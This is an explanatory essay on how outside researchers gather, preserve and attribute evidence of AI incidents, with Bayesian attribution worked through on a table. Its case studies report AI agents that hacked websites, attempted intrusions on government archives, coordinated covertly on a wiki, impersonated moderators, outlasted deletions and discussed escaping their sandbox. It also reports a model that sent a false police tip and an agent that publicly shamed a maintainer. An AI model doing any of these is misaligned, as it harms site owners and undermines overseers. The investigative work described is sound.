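# How outsiders should disclose AI incidents they can see only in part

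## Who the outsiders are and why their position is different

On September 30, 2026, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada, apparently without success. The lab found traces of the attempts months later in a public web archive in Portugal. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that they "do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics resembled earlier activity they had traced to that company.

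Transluce had told the Canadian government two days before. The government's cyber security centre answered the next day that it knew of possible suspicious agent activity and had no indication of a breach, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing, as quoted in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Transluce did not have the logs that could settle the question, which would be held by whoever ran the agents.

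Outsiders, such as Transluce, observe an AI system's effects without access to its logs, prompts, weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or staff. They see only results, such as a request on a server, an edit on a wiki or a strange answer on a screen, and have to infer what produced them, so most of their evidence is circumstantial. Disclosure means telling somebody what they noticed, whether that is one company in private or the public. Software security has had customs for disclosure for about thirty years. People who report AI incidents have borrowed some of these customs, which fit badly in places.

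### Incidents, flaws, hazards and vulnerabilities

The vocabulary is not fully settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It is the paper's broadest term, and it applies even if nobody meant harm and no harm has happened yet. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines a vulnerability in the same words, and the only difference it gives is that safety engineers say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" and mean threats to software.

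The Canadian case shows how the terms differ. What happened to the archive's search page in May and June was an incident only because it broke rules, since nobody has found any harm or loss. The flaw is the agent's readiness to try an attack during a records search, and it would be a flaw even if the agent had never come near the archive. The hazard is the combination of such an agent, an obscure question and an internet connection. If the archive's search software had contained a security hole, that would have been a vulnerability for the archive to fix.

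Whether an event counts as an incident or only as a hazard depends largely on what one accepts as harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents and hazards, had to decide this about a German wiki where thousands of AI agents had left each other messages. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) classifies the event as an incident, on the ground that taking over a website harms property and disrupts a virtual community. That community had made about 20 edits in ten years. This does not make the label wrong, but "incident" covers a wide range of severity, and a reader who sees only the word learns little about how serious the event was.

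*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a "flaw" differently, as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. This works well for someone who can consult a document in which the developer sets out that intent, but it is awkward for an outsider who does not know which model was involved. The definition that Longpre and colleagues use is vaguer but easier to apply from outside, because it includes implicit policies. An outsider can know without seeing a design document that a system searching for old divorce records should not attack the archive.

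The developer is the company that built the model, and the operator is the person or organisation that was running it when the event occurred. They may be the same, as when a company tests its own agents, but anyone who rents access to a model or downloads one can be its operator.

### What each kind of outsider can see

A user sees a conversation, or the work an agent did for them. No other outsider gets closer to the model, and a user can at least repeat the request. But the user does not see any instructions a company placed before the conversation, and often cannot tell which model answered. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another firm's product. Developers told the researchers that effective repairs depend on knowing the version, access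 channel and location, but a user may know only that the model was called Claude.

An affected party is anyone whom the incident harmed or whose system it touched. A website's owner has its server logs, which can be the best record available outside the operator, but often has no reason to look at them or no way to know what they mean. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, on which agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. Researchers found the activity. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News reported that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. The public learned from Anthropic that an AI had written it.

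Affected parties also see only their own servers. In late 2024, individual museums, libraries and archives began to report that bots, apparently collecting data to train AI models, were straining their online collections and sometimes breaking them. No institution could tell whether it was an outlier or an early sign of a wider problem. To find out, GLAM-E Lab sent heritage institutions a survey in April 2025 for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*.

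Independent researchers, by contrast, see a little of the activity on many sites. They collect public traces and look for common features, such as odd names or repeated phrases. By early September 2026, volunteers on the chat service Discord had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But these researchers lack information about why the agents acted. Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors found about 18,000 agent posts on the German wiki. They write in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that "we can only see what the agents wrote on the wiki". The agents' chain of thought, the running text in which a model reasons before it acts, stayed inside OpenAI. The four researchers expected it to reveal much more about motive and strategy.

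Public traces also have gaps, so an outsider can often show that something happened but will find it much harder to show that nothing more did. A week before the Canadian report, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, described attempts against three other data providers, none of which appeared to have worked. They added that their records were incomplete and that they could not rule out successful attempts by routes that left no public trace.

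A journalist usually sees the least at first hand but can question the most people. Much of the work is taking one outsider's evidence to others who might confirm or dispute it. Nolan asked OpenAI to comment on the newly found websites, and the company did not immediately respond. Axios warned readers that much of what the volunteers had found lacked independent confirmation. Insiders also leak to journalists, so a reporter who starts as an outsider can later obtain a company's internal documents.

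The roles overlap in practice. A teacher who finds strange edits on a class wiki and then searches for the same phrases elsewhere is both an affected party and a researcher. The distinction still helps readers know what kind of gap to expect in the evidence.

### Leakers and invited evaluators

Unlike an outsider, an employee who leaks can read the logs, or knows someone who can, and seldom has to guess which company ran the agent. But the employee has a duty of confidence and could lose their job. Outsiders usually owe the company no secrecy, though users have at least accepted its terms of service. Their difficulty is that they know too little about what happened.

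The German wiki case suggests that a company can know about an incident weeks before outsiders do. Von Arx and her co-authors found visits to the wiki from internet addresses related to OpenAI beginning on June 21, with 33 addresses on June 26 alone. They published on September 4. If they read those visits correctly, people at OpenAI had known for about ten weeks what outsiders had to piece together. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reported that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident itself, but the visits are circumstantial evidence of what the company knew.

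Evaluators whom a company lets in stand between insiders and outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation group, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. That access let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write about the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as no outsider could have done. Such access comes with conditions. Their report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Transluce, which also evaluates models by arrangement with developers, warns in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that binding non-disclosure agreements may keep it from following its usual practice.

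Outsiders are still useful when evaluators have been given access. OpenAI and METR both published their final reports on the Hugging Face hack on August 26, and neither explicitly mentions the German wiki, which outsiders made public nine days later. Von Arx and her co-authors think the wiki agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so the wiki may have fallen outside the question the evaluators were given access to answer.

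### What software disclosure assumes

The nearest established model for an outsider is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling the maker of a product about a flaw privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The finder works out how to trigger the flaw and reports it to the maker, who reproduces it and releases a patch. The details then become public, ideally before criminals find the flaw themselves. If the maker does not answer, or several makers share the flaw, a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can pass reports between finders, makers and the public. Cattell and colleagues describe how well established the practice is. A shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities has existed since 1999, US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software manufacturers to run a disclosure process.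 Following the procedure also protects finders, because it is evidence of their good faith. Further protection can come from a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans.

All this assumes that the maker can reproduce the bug. Outsiders often cannot reproduce an AI incident. Models are probabilistic, so the same request may not produce the same behaviour. Most consumer models also run on the company's own servers, where, as Cattell and colleagues point out, users cannot see which version they are getting and cannot reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. Incidents involving agents are even harder to reproduce, because the task and the surroundings matter as much as the model. Anyone can check that the archived requests to the Canadian archive exist, but nobody outside can put the same agents back on the same job to see whether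 they do it again. Transluce's policy reflects this difference. It requires a security vulnerability to be reproducible and to have a specific, feasible technical fix, and it puts most problems of model behaviour in a separate category that Transluce handles case by case.

Reproduction also matters because a report worth making may rest on one event that no one can repeat. People expect AI models to make some mistakes, and the maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one message that slips past it. Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum from errors that matter only in bulk to things that a developer finds unacceptable even once. A hacking attempt on a government archive is surely near the second end, so even a single trace of one can be worth reporting.

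AI incidents can also be harder to fix. A conventional bug sits in a known piece of code, and changing the code removes it. The remedy for a model's behaviour may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for, and some behaviours are unsolved research problems. After the false tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", which is less than ruling it out. One of the main reasons for keeping a report private is to give the maker time to finish the repair, and that reason is weaker when the repair only makes the behaviour less likely. It still partly applies, because an AI incident can include an ordinary security problem. Some of the agents that Nolan wrote about had used digital passcodes that people had carelessly left on public pages, and the owner of a leaked passcode can cancel it in minutes.

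The hardest difference is attribution, the claim that a particular system, operator or company was behind an event. Someone who finds a bug in a word processor knows whose product it is, but someone who finds strange requests in a public archive may not know whether an AI sent them, which model it was, who was running it or what that person had asked for. Each of these is a separate claim. Of the five investigations on the mid-October 2026 list in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, two carry the note "Model and operator unknown". A third names several models, including Grok 4.5, that tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs. Even then, knowing the developer does not identify the operator, because many people can run a benchmark.

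Sometimes the company confirms its role. On the day Cable and colleagues published their earlier report, Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. These were probably the same events the report described. In the Canadian case, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the findings. An outsider who names a company before it has admitted anything is making an accusation, and often only the company has the records to confirm or refute it.

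### The decisions in order

Outsiders first have to decide what to save, since wiki moderators delete pages and websites keep their records for different lengths of time. They then need to judge what the saved traces show, and how sure they can be about each of the event, the AI and the company, before considering whether to warn anyone. Two mistakes are easy to confuse at that point. A false alarm is a public warning whose central claim turns out to be wrong, while a premature alarm is one published before the evidence supports it, even if it later proves true. Staying silent can also be a mistake if the agents are still active.

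An outsider who decides to speak has to choose whom to tell first, which is not obvious when they know the affected party but not the developer. They then have to decide how long to wait before going public, and find out what defamation law allows them to say about a named company on incomplete evidence. The notice they write must be worded no more strongly than the evidence supports. After publication, they must choose where to record the incident and how to correct the account if better evidence turns up.

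## Collecting and preserving evidence from outside

On June 2, 2026, a moderator of DSEWiki, the German wiki where AI agents were leaving each other messages, deleted some odd pages as spam. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the date in a timeline written on the day the story broke. Nobody could have expected the moderator to recognise AI agents. But outsiders did not find the activity until late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, and they could read the deleted pages only because the wiki had kept its old edits. Most evidence of an AI incident sits on systems that belong to somebody else, who may delete it for good reasons or let it expire. An outsider who notices something strange should therefore save it before working out what it means.

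### What an outsider can gather

Wikis keep unusually good records. An edit history normally lists every change with its time, its text and the name or internet address of whoever made it. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, also releases files of editing records for anyone to download, but one set, described in Peixoto's *edit_wikinews*, omits the text itself, all edits to pages that have since disappeared, and edits whose author someone has hidden. Since 2025, unregistered editors on Wikimedia sites can also appear under automatic temporary names instead of their internet addresses, so an investigation that relied on addresses, as the one into DSEWiki did, would be harder there now. The outsider should save the page, its history and the permanent link to each version before asking a moderator about the edits, since the moderator may well respond by deleting them.

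Web archives hold pages that the original site has changed or lost. Anyone can ask the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to save a page. The copy carries a date that the outsider cannot set or alter, which makes it more convincing than a screenshot. Outsiders cannot rely on the archive alone, because it excludes some sites. Volunteers revised Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* more than 130 times between December 2025 and August 2026. For a site on that list, the outsider's own copy may be the only one. Archived copies can also mislead. The pages of shared ChatGPT conversations have at times contained the IP address of whoever opened them, so the Wayback Machine's copies contain the archive's addresses, which a careless reader could mistake for the user's.

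Some useful archives were created for other purposes. The security service urlquery scans web pages on request and keeps a public record of the results. Cable and colleagues found about 30,000 scans there, spread over November 2025 to September 2026, that potentially came from agents. Those records moved the earliest known activity back to at least March 6, more than two months before the first edits on DSEWiki.

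A typical line in a server log records the time of a request, the address it came from, the page requested and whether the request succeeded. Unless the logs are already public, only the affected party can lawfully hand them over, and many servers delete their logs automatically after a few weeks. Often the most useful thing an outsider can do is ask the affected party to copy the logs immediately, even if nobody has time to read them yet.

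The Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites and published its findings on October 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation believes that agents run by OpenAI made unapproved edits, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The foundation released a list of the edits, so outsiders can look them up, but they can't check the cause of the outage because sites normally keep their traffic records private. The foundation also said its search focused on agents operated by OpenAI, so the results reveal little about how much other companies' agents did on the same sites.

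An internet address means little until someone connects it to an organisation. Microsoft publishes the ranges of addresses that its cloud service, Azure, uses, and OpenAI publishes ranges for its web crawlers. These lists change, and an address can pass from one customer to another, so it is better to save the list as it stood at the time of the event than to look up an address months later. Timestamps can also mislead, because a wiki in Germany, an archive in Portugal and a screenshot from California may all show local time, and an error of a few hours can reverse the apparent order of two events. The usual remedy is to convert every time to UTC, the world's reference time, and keep the original value beside it.

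Agents sometimes name themselves. These names are easy to search for but can easily be invented, so they are more useful for finding traces than for explaining them. On DSEWiki, the agents also impersonated the site's moderators, so an outsider cannot assume that an edit under a moderator's name came from a moderator.

Finally, users post transcripts of their own conversations with AI models, either as screenshots or as share links generated by the chatbot's website. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) says that nobody can doctor a share link, and that it usually shows much more of the conversation. Anyone can fake a screenshot, but screenshots cover agents that work outside a chat window, and people tend to add an explanation when they post them. A genuine share link can still mislead, because the user may have given the model instructions that the shared page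 does not show. The user can also delete the link, so the page needs to be saved like any other.

### Keeping a record that others can check

An outsider who saves a file as evidence needs to be able to show that it has not changed since. The standard tool for this is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The outsider calculates the file's hash, commonly with SHA-256, and sends it to somebody else, such as a lawyer or a colleague, or posts it publicly. Anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation and compare the results. A match shows that the file has not changed since the outsider shared the hash, but not that it was genuine to begin with, so it also helps to have a copy in an independent archive.

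A dated log of steps is at least as important. For each step, it should record the time, web address, search terms and results, including searches that found nothing. Without the failed searches, nobody can tell whether the outsider found ten affected sites after checking twenty or two thousand. If an AI model helped with the search, the log should also include the prompts and the model's answers, and a person needs to open every page cited in those answers.

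Memory and press coverage are poor substitutes for such a log. The DSEWiki report describes, in an appendix that Willison quotes, asking Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for ideas about where to look. Two days after the report's publication, *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that researchers found the message boards partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model. Both accounts may be true, since several groups were searching by then, but only a written record made at the time could settle the question.

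It also helps to keep the raw material in one folder that nobody edits and interpretation in another. The wiki posts, for example, are raw material, but any account of the task the agents had been given is interpretation, and people who started from the same report have disagreed about it. Von Arx and her co-authors concluded that the agents were doing timed web-lookup tasks, but said they did not know whether this was training or testing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described it as probably a test of hacking ability. Readers can go back to the posts and judge, which they could not do if only a summary had been published.

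### The DSEWiki investigation

After the Hugging Face hack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open internet. They had no tip to start from, so they tried several ways of looking. In one, they asked Kimi K3 to list every category of software that might be writeable even with restricted internet access. The list included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the second wiki program it named was the one whose weakness the agents had used. This was clever, but it limited what they could find, because a search for agents that write on old wikis will not discover agents that do something else.

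According to the report published on collusion.wiki on September 4, the agents first tried to edit a public wiki on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24, on DSEWiki. Activity jumped from June 16, and Willison counted about 13,000 edits in a week. Three days into that week, an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so it would last longer.

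Most of the deleted pages survive because DSEWiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters. A neighbouring wiki that the agents used saves only edits of more than 100. Researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from these records, but a few are permanently lost. Very short messages are the most likely to be missing, so a count of how often agents exchanged quick greetings or one-word answers would be too low.

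Ars Technica counted 3,700 different names used by the agents, but the number of agents may differ because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. Nolan reported that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The addresses are firmer evidence than the names. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 DSEWiki edits came from Azure. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other customers, so the figure narrows down where the edits came from without identifying who was behind them. The agents also used other cloud services and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, which may account for some of the remaining 250 or so edits.

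The authors believe OpenAI found the message board, largely because of the order of events in late June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, then abruptly stopped on June 22, the day after the first visits from OpenAI-related addresses. The authors think it likely that somebody saw the wiki and switched the agents off. But the busiest day of visits was June 26, four days after the edits stopped, when 30% of all the activity they ascribe to people at OpenAI took place. OpenAI may have stopped the agents first and studied the wiki afterwards, or the run may have ended on schedule while a few curious employees had a look. If OpenAI did shut the agents down, their brief return on July 1 and 2 also needs explaining. Willison notes that these last edits were on a different topic, so they may have come from another run.

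Press totals for the number of edits differ from the report's. The Next Web, citing Reuters, gives more than 15,000 and ICTbusiness nearly 17,000, while the report gives about 18,000. None of the three explains the differences, but two causes seem likely. The report's figure probably covers every wiki the agents used, since the report says only that the majority of the activity was on DSEWiki. Reuters also ran its story on the day the report came out, so its reporters may have worked from an earlier draft. The report kept changing after publication. Willison, writing on the first day, places the earliest test edits on the practice page of the UseModWiki site, but the report has since named publictestwiki.com for the same date. The episode lasted just under six weeks if counted from the first successful edit on DSEWiki to the last, or seven and a half weeks if counted from the first attempt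 anywhere. Anyone who cites a number from a report like this should save the version it came from and give the date.

The authors released their data so that "anyone can replicate our findings", as Larsen put it in a quote given by Mowshowitz. Within hours, Willison had turned it into a database searchable in a browser. The release contains only what the authors believe came from AI agents, plus the moderators' deletions. That protects human users, but nobody can check from the download alone whether the authors mistook some people for agents. This hardly matters on a wiki with 20 edits in the previous decade, but it would matter a lot on a busy site. Publishing a sample of the edits classed as human, with names removed, would let others test the sorting.

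### The volunteers who looked for more sites

Within a few hours of the report's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites it had not mentioned. He told Axios that he had given the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, listed at least 14 sites within days, and Von Arx and her co-authors added ten sites to their own report. If they had published only a summary, much of this would probably have taken far longer.

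The finds varied in quality, and most consisted of a handful of posts. Axios also reported that volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) was more definite about the company. The story rested on six groups of independent investigators and on data that Reuters had reviewed, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Agreement between the groups is stronger evidence if they used different kinds of trace, because groups that all search for fingerprints from one published dataset share any mistakes in it. At least Wiedermann-Möller worked this way.

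Nolan reported that volunteer researchers found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, looked at a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, with queries for FBI crime data inside the requests. An unusual task that appears in two places is better evidence of a link than a shared name, because someone unrelated is less likely to produce it by chance. Byrd told Nolan that the new sites pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report, so the report's start and end dates reflect what its authors had found by then, and the agents may have been active for longer.

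### Collecting incidents by the thousand

Investigations like these start from a single event. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, instead collected reports in bulk from the social network X. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. Their method shows how much outsiders can learn without any AI company's cooperation.

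The researchers first gathered 3,391,950 posts dated between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. Many of these were only posts that might contain evidence of a problem, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when uncertain. Only 895 scored 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event and removed laboratory experiments, which left 698 incidents.

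Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest accepted score. A 5 means that scheming looked more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report had credibility problems. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who turned it down. Shambaugh wrote about the incident, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not tell it to behave that way. This shows how a case gets stronger when the affected party and the operator both add what they have.

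To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts. They agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' joint scores. It was the best of nine models on the same posts, so 0.77 is probably a little high, but the model still seems to score about as consistently as people do. This doesn't show that the posts are true, because a convincing fake would fool both the experts and the model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some reports may be inauthentic. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines and a sudden rise in reports is worth investigating even though a single report proves little.

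The headline result is a 4.9-fold rise in the incidents the researchers counted, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Because complaints in general grew so much more slowly than incidents, the rise doesn't seem to be merely the result of people becoming keener to complain about AI. The daily counts also differ by far more than chance would explain.

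This is decent evidence that something changed, but it does not show that AI models became five times as likely to scheme. Nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations and agent runs took place in those months. If people gave agents five times as much work, the same rate of misbehaviour would produce five times as many incidents. People may also have learned to recognise scheming and attach better screenshots, so more posts would meet the threshold. Users choose what to post, and they favour strange or funny incidents. Successfully hidden behaviour never appears in the data. A collection like this can establish that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory, and a sharp rise can help investigators decide where to look. To estimate how often it happens, they would need a random sample of use, which only developers and some large operators could draw.

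### Limits on collecting

Outsiders should limit themselves to reading what is already public or what its owner has handed over, and should not test other people's systems. They should not repeat an agent's attack to see whether the vulnerability is real, or log in with a passcode an agent left behind, even just to confirm that it works. Such tests carry legal risk, can harm the affected party a second time, and add the outsider's own traffic to the record. Even reading a public page can leave a trace. DSEWiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, and Von Arx and her co-authors warn readers about this and host their own copy of the pages.

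Public traces often contain information that should not spread further. The Vanderbilt page exposed one user's access key to anyone who opened it, and wiki histories can contain the addresses of ordinary editors. The DSEWiki report tried to remove all personally identifying information before releasing anything. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and used only language models that do not keep their inputs for training. Redaction makes a claim harder to check, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the unredacted original offline, publish the redacted copy with the original's hash, and show the original only to people who need it, such as the affected party.

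Evidence becomes less reliable once a story is public. A prankster could create a fake site in minutes using the same names and phrases that let volunteers find new sites within hours. Other AI agents could also read the coverage and pick up the names without anyone planning it. The best protection is an independent record of when a page existed. A page that an archive captured before September 4 is very unlikely to be an imitation of the DSEWiki posts, while one that first appears on September 10 could easily be, so it needs other support, such as server logs.

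Investigators can also withhold a few distinctive markers and publish only a hash of the list, so that they can later prove which ones they already knew about. A newly found site that shows the secret markers as well as the published ones is then much more likely to be genuine. However, volunteers have fewer markers to search with. For DSEWiki, full release was probably the better choice, because agents had used many other sites that nobody had yet examined, and some might have deleted their records while the researchers withheld the markers.

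## Judging what the evidence shows

A headline such as "OpenAI's agents hacked the archive" combines several claims, and an outsider may have good evidence for some and almost none for others. It helps to judge five claims separately: something happened, an AI system did it, a particular company's system did it, the system acted without instruction, and the company knew. Each is generally harder to support than the one before, because the records that would settle it are harder for outsiders to see. A web archive may hold copies of hostile requests, but the agent's instructions are stored on the operator's computers, and what an executive knew may be recorded only in a private email or not at all.

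No claim can be more probable than a claim it depends on. If an outsider is 90% sure that an AI sent the requests, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI was OpenAI's if one did, they should be only 72% sure that OpenAI's AI sent them. But not every one of the five claims depends on the one before it. An outsider can sometimes learn that an agent acted without instruction and still not know which company built it.

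### What happened, and whether an AI did it

Sometimes an apparent incident is only a faked screenshot or suspicious-looking traces of a website owner's own tests. A copy in an independent archive makes forgery much less likely, and one email to the owner can rule out a test. More often, people agree that something happened but disagree about how serious it was. On June 17, agents that were apparently looking up school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website through the Portuguese web archive. In their report of September 30, Cable and colleagues identified one of these requests as a crude hacking attempt that failed. The archive's copies show that somebody sent it, but not what happened deeper in the department's systems. The department said it had seen no impact on its services, which suggests that the attempt failed but doesn't prove it.

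In the 40 seconds before that attempt, the agents had tried a series of strange values where the site expected a state's number. The researchers said they could not tell what these values were for without the agents' reasoning. An agent clumsily guessing how the site numbers its states would have done much the same.

To show that an AI was responsible, an outsider has to rule out a person, an ordinary script and ordinary malware. Speed rules out a person typing but not a script, so adaptation is better evidence. On March 6, according to the September 23 report by Cable and colleagues, something tried to fetch Thai drug-enforcement statistics through the scanning service urlquery. It asked directly, then tried a different service, and finally wrote a small program to get around the obstacle. A skilled person could have done this once, but from mid-April thousands of requests used the same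 technique on many data sources, and few people would put that much effort into so many obscure questions.

The subject of the requests also helps to identify the sender. Malware is usually written to get money, passwords or lasting control of a computer, but the Education Department requests were for figures such as the number of school counsellors in Georgia. They matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of search tasks from Google. The question compares the number of counsellors with the number of reported victims of racial bullying in four states. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the settings needed to answer this question. It is hard to think of anyone who would send them except an AI under test or somebody imitating one.

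Hugging Face had a harder case in July, because the intruder did steal passwords and move between groups of servers, as a criminal would. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, nevertheless described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and found thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments. This is good evidence that software carried out the attack, but weaker evidence for "end to end", since a person could have chosen the target and looked in from time to time. The description turned out to be right, but the notice does not explain how the company ruled out such involvement.

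### Whose system it was

Hugging Face was more careful about the model in the same notice. It said it did not know which one powered the agents, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model (one tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible, as Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, recounted in a letter to the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later identified the main model as an internal research prototype that the company had not meant to release.

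Hugging Face had complete access to its own logs, which is more than most outsiders get, and the correct answer still wasn't on its list. Any list of rival explanations should leave some probability for one that nobody has thought of. The notice held up well after the correct answer was discovered because its central claim did not depend on the guesses. If Hugging Face had announced that a particular downloadable model was probably to blame, the warning about AI-led attacks would still have been true, but people would remember the accusation.

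When agents seem to identify themselves, spoofing is an obvious alternative explanation, since anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username. A less obvious possibility is that the named company developed the model but someone else was operating it. OpenAI has described tests in which one of its models got onto the internet by mistake, apparently exploited a basic weakness in a real website and used login details it found. Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models, was running the tests, so an accusation that OpenAI had attacked the site would have identified the developer correctly but not the operator. Irregular also reported related incidents with other labs' models in the same test environment, so traffic from one place can involve several developers.

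Tactics can mislead in the same way, because a tactic helps attribution only to the extent that other companies' agents don't use it. After the Hugging Face and DSEWiki incidents, many people came to associate OpenAI with agents that leave each other messages. But according to the law firm Steptoe, separate agents also turned a public code repository into a shared message board in cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, and most of them were Anthropic's Mythos 5. Better evidence includes internet addresses the company itself controls, activity that starts and stops with its known runs, and details only the operator could have known. The company's own confirmation is usually better still.

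### An attribution in numbers

Suppose a library finds thousands of strange requests in its server logs. It is already convinced that AI agents sent them, and it wants to know whether OpenAI was running the agents. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

Before looking at any clues, the library estimates a 20% probability that OpenAI ran the agents, because several developers and many customers run agents. This starting estimate is called the prior, and it is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. The library then assigns each clue a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue if OpenAI ran the agents divided by the probability of seeing it if somebody else did. If the clues are independent, multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives the final odds.

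| Clue | Probability if OpenAI ran the agents | Probability if somebody else did | Likelihood ratio | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' names mention OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| Most requests come from Microsoft's cloud, Azure | 60% | 20% | 3 | 79% |
| The requests stop on the same day as a swarm that OpenAI has admitted running | 30% | 5% | 6 | 96% |

The final odds are 1/4 × 5 × 3 × 6, or 22.5 to 1, which is a probability (the posterior) of about 96%. The prior still matters, because a library that started at 5% would end at 83% with the same clues.

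Suppose the library also notices that many requests carry the tag "oai" and that the agents sign their messages as OpenAI researchers. An agent that believed it was OpenAI's would probably use the names, the tag and the signature together, and so would a prankster who wanted people to think it was OpenAI's. The library should therefore ask how probable the tag is given the names. If the tag would accompany such names 80% of the time when OpenAI ran the agents and 70% of the time when somebody else did, its ratio is only 1.14, and it raises the probability from the 56% reached with the names alone to 59%. Giving each of the three clues a ratio of 5, as if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability from 20% to 97%.

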